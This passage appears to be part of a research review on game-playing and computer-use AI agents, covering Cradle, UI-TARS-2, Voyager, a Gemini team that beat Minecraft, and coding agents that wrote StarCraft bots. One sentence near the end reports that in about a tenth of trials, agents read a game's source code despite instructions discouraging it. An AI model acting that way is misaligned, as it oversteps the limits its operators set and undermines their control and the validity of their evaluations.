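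Cradle also attempted five tasks in each of five applications: the Chrome browser, Outlook, the video editor CapCut, the photo editor Meitu and the office program Feishu. Its success varied. It sometimes failed to press Save in an open dialog box, and it had more trouble in programs with unusual layouts.

OSWorld is a more standard test, with scripts that check whether an agent has completed each task. GPT-4o completed 5.0% of the tasks (about 19) by itself and 7.8% (about 29) as part of Cradle. Eight of the ten extra successes came from the 49 tasks in professional software. Tan and colleagues credit Cradle's review of its own actions, which helped it recognise impossible tasks. GPT-4o scored the same on office tasks with and without Cradle.

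Cradle uses GPT-4o without additional training, so its knowledge of farming and email came from GPT-4o's general training. Cradle shows that one agent can operate games and office programs through the same controls, but its OSWorld score is not evidence that playing games makes an agent better at using software.

Cradle's failures suggest one way game training might help. GPT-4o often couldn't find what it was looking for, such as an enemy, the square in front of a farmer or a button in Outlook. A model that learned to find things more reliably in games might also do so in other software, though the Cradle experiments didn't test this.

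### Training on games and software together

UI-TARS-2 trained on both games and desktop software, using the same clicks, key presses and scrolling in each. Its games were small browser games, such as 2048 and a snake puzzle, which look and behave much more like ordinary software than Genshin Impact does.

The ByteDance team did not combine games and software in a single run of reinforcement learning, because it expected that to be unstable and too expensive. It started from one model and trained separate copies on web research, general web tasks, games and other domains. It then merged the copies by taking a weighted average of their parameters:

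$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_k \alpha_k \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1, \quad \alpha_k \geq 0.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the set of parameters learned in domain $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is its share of the average.

UI-TARS-2 scored 47.5% on OSWorld, compared with 43.0% for the model before reinforcement learning. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the score rose from 64.6% to 73.3%. Most of the software practice took place in web browsers, so these gains are good evidence of transfer from web pages to other software. (The scores date from September 2025 and are too old to show what computer-use agents can do now.)

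How much the games contributed is unknown. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* attributes the gains to the browser tasks, and it gives no results for a version merged without the copy trained on games. It reports that the merged model kept the performance of the specialised copies and did almost as well as the best specialist on tasks combining several domains. These results give no sign that games raised desktop scores beyond what software training achieved, but that may be because averaging parameters is a poor way to let one skill improve another.

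The game scores are better evidence about transfer from desktop software to games. The team tested three computer-use agents on 15 browser games from its own collection and scaled the scores so that the human average is 100.

| Agent | 15 browser games | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2 | 59.8 | 47.5% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 24.7 | 42.9% |
| Anthropic's computer-use agent | 21.6 | – |

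OpenAI's agent was close to UI-TARS-2 on desktop tasks but far behind it in the games. UI-TARS-2 had an advantage because it had trained on these games. Still, skill with desktop software evidently did not make OpenAI's agent good at simple games controlled with the same mouse and keyboard.

In another experiment, the team measured transfer between interfaces directly. They trained agents to look up answers to difficult questions, either through the screen alone or with extra tools such as a terminal. One agent trained both ways, with half as much data for each as an agent that trained only one way. It still did better on screen-only tasks than the agent trained only on those. It probably transferred knowledge of how to search for an answer, since an agent doesn't learn where to click by using a terminal.

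Game-TARS's developers wanted it to become a general computer-use agent, but *Game-TARS* reports no desktop score, and its "GUI tasks" are Minecraft menus. Even a high desktop score would not have shown whether the skill came from games, because the training data included ordinary computer tasks.

A better experiment would train two copies of the same vision-language model on the same desktop recordings. One copy would also train on games and the other on an equal amount of unrelated material, so that extra training couldn't explain a difference between them. If the copy trained on games then did better on OSWorld, the games would be the likely reason.

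### Game recordings and robots

Choi and colleagues ran a similar experiment in October 2025 but tested the result on robots. They started from InternVL3-1B, a one-billion-parameter vision-language model. They trained one version on 259 hours of people playing PC games, and another on the same recordings plus about 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay that their inverse dynamics model labelled. They then trained both versions and the original model on robot tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

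| Test | No game training | Human recordings | Human recordings and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated robot arm) | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| Real robot arm, placing a cube in a box | 70.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |

Most of the improvement on LIBERO came from its long tasks, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. The original model already succeeded more than 93% of the time on each of the other three task groups. With the real arm, each version made only 30 attempts, and the difference of three successes could easily be chance.

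The YouTube recordings helped with navigation but lowered the score on LIBERO. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects requires precise human examples, while navigation depends more on planning. This is plausible because the inverse dynamics model introduces errors that are absent from recordings of real key presses.

Robot arms don't use keyboard commands, so the model had to learn a completely new set of actions before it could use anything from the games. The results support the finding from Gato that training can carry over between very different action formats, as long as the agent trains further on the new one. A shared keyboard and mouse interface may make transfer to software easier, but it doesn't seem essential for every kind of transfer.

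It is less clear what the model learned from the games. The version without game training got no other training instead, so the improvement might have come from watching a lot of video rather than from predicting what players pressed. Recordings of office work might have helped the robots just as much. The researchers' recording software can capture any desktop program, but they chose games because games are varied and raise fewer privacy concerns. They did not test whether the game recordings also made the model better at using desktop software.

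## Why do some of the strongest game agents still use game-specific interfaces?

Some of the strongest game agents use game-specific interfaces because a good one leaves the agent much less to do, and a language model that writes code can use one without retraining. In October 2026, four such agents defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss, without seeing the screen or pressing a key. Agents can also play well without a game-specific interface, as Lumine 2 did when it finished its games with only a screen, keyboard and mouse. The drawbacks of a game-specific interface are that somebody has to build it and that it may show the agent things a player can't see.

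### Voyager and its saved programs

In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short JavaScript programs that call Mineflayer, an open-source library for making Minecraft bots. Mineflayer exchanges messages with the game's server, which is the kind of interface that *Game-TARS* criticises.

Voyager improves without any change to GPT-4's weights. It prompts GPT-4 to suggest a suitable next task, such as crafting a stone shovel, given what the character is carrying and what is nearby. It then prompts GPT-4 separately to write a program for the task. Mineflayer runs the program and returns text, including any error messages, and Voyager uses another prompt to have GPT-4 check whether the task is complete. If it isn't, GPT-4 revises the program, for up to four rounds. Voyager saves each successful program with a description and includes the five most relevant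 to the new task in later prompts.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It made iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one. The researchers then moved it to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, such as making a golden sword. It completed each task in all three attempts.

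Without its saved programs, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts at new tasks, though making a diamond pickaxe took an average of 36 rounds instead of 19. Most of what it needed for these tasks evidently came from GPT-4 and the Mineflayer library rather than from its earlier practice.

### What the library does in a short program

Suppose a character is standing near a crafting table and needs a wooden pickaxe. A program in Voyager's style could be this short:

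```javascript
async function makeWoodenPickaxe(bot) {
  await mineBlock(bot, "oak_log", 2);
  await craftItem(bot, "oak_planks", 2);
  await craftItem(bot, "stick", 1);
  await craftItem(bot, "wooden_pickaxe", 1);
}
```

The first line inside the function gets two logs. `mineBlock` searches the game's map data for oak logs within 32 blocks, then has the character walk to each one, break it and pick it up. According to Mineflayer's package page, a plugin plans the route using A\*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths. VPT has to do all of this by sight, with key presses and mouse movements.

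The other three lines do the crafting. `craftItem` finds the crafting table, moves the character within sight of it, looks up the recipe and makes the item. GPT-4 can therefore craft a pickaxe without opening a menu, moving a pointer or working out where the ingredients go. It still needs the information that a pickaxe requires planks and sticks, and has to make them in the right order. A model can learn both from text about Minecraft.

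The Voyager team built the macros `mineBlock` and `craftItem` from Mineflayer's own macros. GPT-4 then combined them into longer ones, not always correctly. One program that Wang and colleagues print, `craftWoodenPlanks`, should mine a log if the character has none. However, it checks which kind of log the character has only once, before mining. If the inventory was empty at the start, it would therefore try to craft planks of an undefined type and fail. It would work the next time, when the character already had a log, so a program can pass Voyager's check once and still be unreliable.

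### Four agents and the Ender Dragon

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes agents that had less help than Voyager. The Google DeepMind researchers used four copies of a general-purpose coding agent, each controlling one character. The agents had Mineflayer and its pathfinding plugin, but no ready-made functions like `mineBlock` and no advice on strategy. They could talk through the game's chat and keep shared notes. A fifth agent only watched and reported.

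The team started in a random survival world on Easy difficulty, with cheat commands disabled. To reach the dragon, players have to collect materials in the Nether and craft them into Eyes of Ender. The eyes lead to an underground stronghold and open its portal to the End, where the dragon lives.

| Time into the run | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | One agent proposed a division of labour |
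| 1 hour 42 minutes | The team opened a portal to the Nether |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | It had 15 of the ender pearls it needed for the eyes |
| 10 hours 46 minutes | One agent calculated where the stronghold was |
| 13 hours 17 minutes | The team opened the portal to the End |
| About 21 hours | One agent pointed out that crystals kept healing the dragon |
| 27 hours 14 minutes | The dragon died |

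The search for the stronghold shows what an agent can do with exact data. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, so two throws from different places give two lines that should cross there. The agent recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds and solved

$$P_1 + t_1 u_1 = P_2 + t_2 u_2,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the places it threw from and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the directions of flight. The lines crossed 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and only 43 metres from the portal room.

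The agents also helped each other recover from accidents. One drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. The drowned agent and another agent told a nearby teammate exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and the teammate collected them with two and a half minutes left.

The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Their programs could read the dragon's health and the phase of its behaviour, but the dragon kept returning to full health. More than seven hours after the team had opened the portal, an agent identified the healing crystals as the cause. Guides to the game explain this, so Gemini's training data very likely included it, but Gemini had failed to use it. The agents then climbed stacks of dirt to reach the crystals and destroyed all ten. The dragon died 39 minutes later.

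In total, the team wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error. Its characters died 605 times. The four players made about 24,000 calls to Gemini, which would cost about $520 at Gemini's introductory price.

Faldor and colleagues state several limits of their run. Mineflayer identified the exact blocks around the agents, even behind solid rock, and planned their routes. The researchers consider playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse much harder. The game was set to Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Gemini already had a lot of knowledge about both Minecraft and Mineflayer, so the run doesn't show how it would play an unfamiliar game. The server also restarted six times. This was a single run, the first they tried, so it can't be used to estimate how often the method would succeed.

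They say this is, to their knowledge, the first time AI agents have completed Minecraft with only the standard library and no game-specific tools written by people. The qualifications matter because two community projects had already reported killing the dragon. One used Claude Opus 5 with 37 high-level Minecraft tools on Normal difficulty. The other played on Peaceful, in a fixed world used for speedruns.

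### Writing programs to play StarCraft

Language models are harder to use in StarCraft because the game keeps running while the model generates a response. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes how research on StarCraft II agents moved from low-level commands to a text interface for high-level strategy, which means the model doesn't have to control individual units.

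In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, models commanded armies in real time in StarCraft: Brood War, an older game in the series. None played beyond a beginner's level. Older models tended to treat it as a turn-based game, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. The most successful version of GPT-6 Astra beat other models in all 18 of its games, but took fewer than 13 actions a minute, far below AlphaStar's rate.

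A model can avoid this delay by writing a program before the match. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to its raw API and an empty file. Each agent wrote a Python program, tested it in practice games and decided when to stop. The finished program then played 16 games on unfamiliar maps without further help from the model. The table gives average win rates in percent for programs developed against two of the game's built-in opponents. Elite is the strongest opponent that follows the game's rules, and Cheater: Insane is the strongest of those that cheat.

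| Model that wrote the program | Against Elite | Against Cheater: Insane |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 69 |

In one session, a program won its game just before the time limit. The agent added logging, replayed the game and found that the program's army was wandering because the program had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. The agent then wrote a systematic search of the map, and the program won the same scenario in 67% less game time. AlphaStar could not inspect its own play in this way.

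These programs are probably still much weaker than AlphaStar. The Elite opponent they beat is fairly weak, since even the AlphaStar agents trained only to imitate people usually beat it, and Huang and Xiao did not test their programs against people. Strong human-written bots are also still ahead in Brood War. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model an hour to write a bot in C++. GPT-6 Astra's bots were the best, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written bots, partly because of the time limit.

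### Can a model simply learn the next API?

A coding model outputs text, which can include a game's commands, whereas AlphaStar's network can output only StarCraft commands. An engineer can move the coding model to another game by giving it new documentation, without changing its weights. The interface is still task-specific, because `craftItem` is not a StarCraft command, but it ties the model to one game much less than AlphaStar's interface did.

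The Gemini run is weak evidence for this argument, because Gemini had learned about Mineflayer in training. Huang and Xiao provide a better test with a roguelike, a type of dungeon game with randomly generated levels. Its author had never published it, so the models could not have read about it. GPT-6 Astra's programs won 97.9% of test games and Claude Fable 5's won 84.8%, while those of the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 won none. The models also needed to experiment. When they had to write a program in one go, even the best averaged no more than 27%. So a strong model can learn an unfamiliar API without retraining, provided it can practise. (In about a tenth of the trials, the agents read the game's source code despite instructions discouraging it, but those trials produced no better results.)

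When a model writes a program to play a game, the program is the policy, because it chooses the actions during play. It works only in that game, so it transfers no better than AlphaStar. It may also fail against a stronger opponent in the same game. GPT-6 Astra's programs written to beat the Elite opponent won at most one of six games against Cheater: Insane. The model can still write a new program for the next game without any change to its weights.

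### What an API requires and reveals

This approach works only if the game has a suitable API. Blizzard provides one for StarCraft II, and open-source developers built Mineflayer for Minecraft, but most commercial games and many desktop programs have nothing comparable. Lumine 2 could learn from so many games because it didn't need an API for any of them. A coding agent might write a missing library, but it would first need a way to read the game's state, which a closed commercial game may not offer.

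An API can also give an agent an unfair advantage. Voyager's instructions tell GPT-4 to search no further than 32 blocks away and add "Do not cheat." Even within that distance, a program can locate the nearest diamond ore through solid rock, while a player has to dig to find it. Wang and colleagues therefore did not compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen, and the Gemini run's success can't be compared with those agents' results either.

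In Xie and colleagues' Minecraft tests, tool commands helped Claude only when it also had a text description of its surroundings. An agent that does well with the extra information Mineflayer provides may therefore do much worse in a program where it has to find things on the screen.

### Putting the task-specific work in software

In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck of Carnegie Mellon University tried the reverse approach in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*. They gave physical and visual tasks a screen interface that an ordinary computer-use agent could operate, building a new program for each of four competitions at a computer vision conference. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini Flash models, used the same prompt and the same keyboard and mouse actions in all four.

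They also compared the screen with a text API that offered the same operations, on a sample of each competition's validation tasks. Each row of the table has its own scoring method, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Competition | Task | Place | API score | Screen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a 3D scan to use, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 26.7 | 28.1 |
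| MeViSv2-Text | Track the objects in a video that match a description | 2nd | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| DialNav | Reach a place by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| VLNVerse | Follow written directions through a building | 6th | 83.9 | 85.2 |

The two versions were never more than four points apart, and the screen did better in two of the four comparisons. This fits the results from the GameWorld browser games, where renaming the commands made almost no difference. Mineflayer gives Minecraft agents different information and much more powerful commands, so they might not do equally well with a screen. Aggarwal and Welleck also designed their screens for this agent, and the software finished each operation before starting the next, so the agent never had to react quickly.

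The agent needed no tuning for any of the competitions, but the software contained specialised models. In OpenSUN3D, the agent moved through the scan and clicked on the right handle. One model then turned the click into a 3D outline. Another, fine-tuned on the dataset the competition's tasks came from, suggested alternatives. In the video task, a separate model outlined each object the agent clicked and tracked it through the video. The competition results therefore don't show how much the agent and each of these models contributed.

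Even so, if the task-specific work is in the software, developers can replace the agent with a better one and keep the rest. Mineflayer was already available when GPT-4 used it to make a diamond tool in one of Voyager's three runs, and three years later a stronger model used it to beat the game. The comparison is loose, since the Gemini team also had four characters and far more calls to the model. AlphaStar's knowledge of StarCraft is in the network itself, so a new network has to learn it again.

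The objection in *Game-TARS* about labour still applies, because somebody has to write and maintain this software for every new task. Coding agents can now do some of that work as they play. During the Minecraft run, they wrote 42 helper functions that stayed available between programs. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function, and a helper with the fix later appeared in 655 programs by all four agents.
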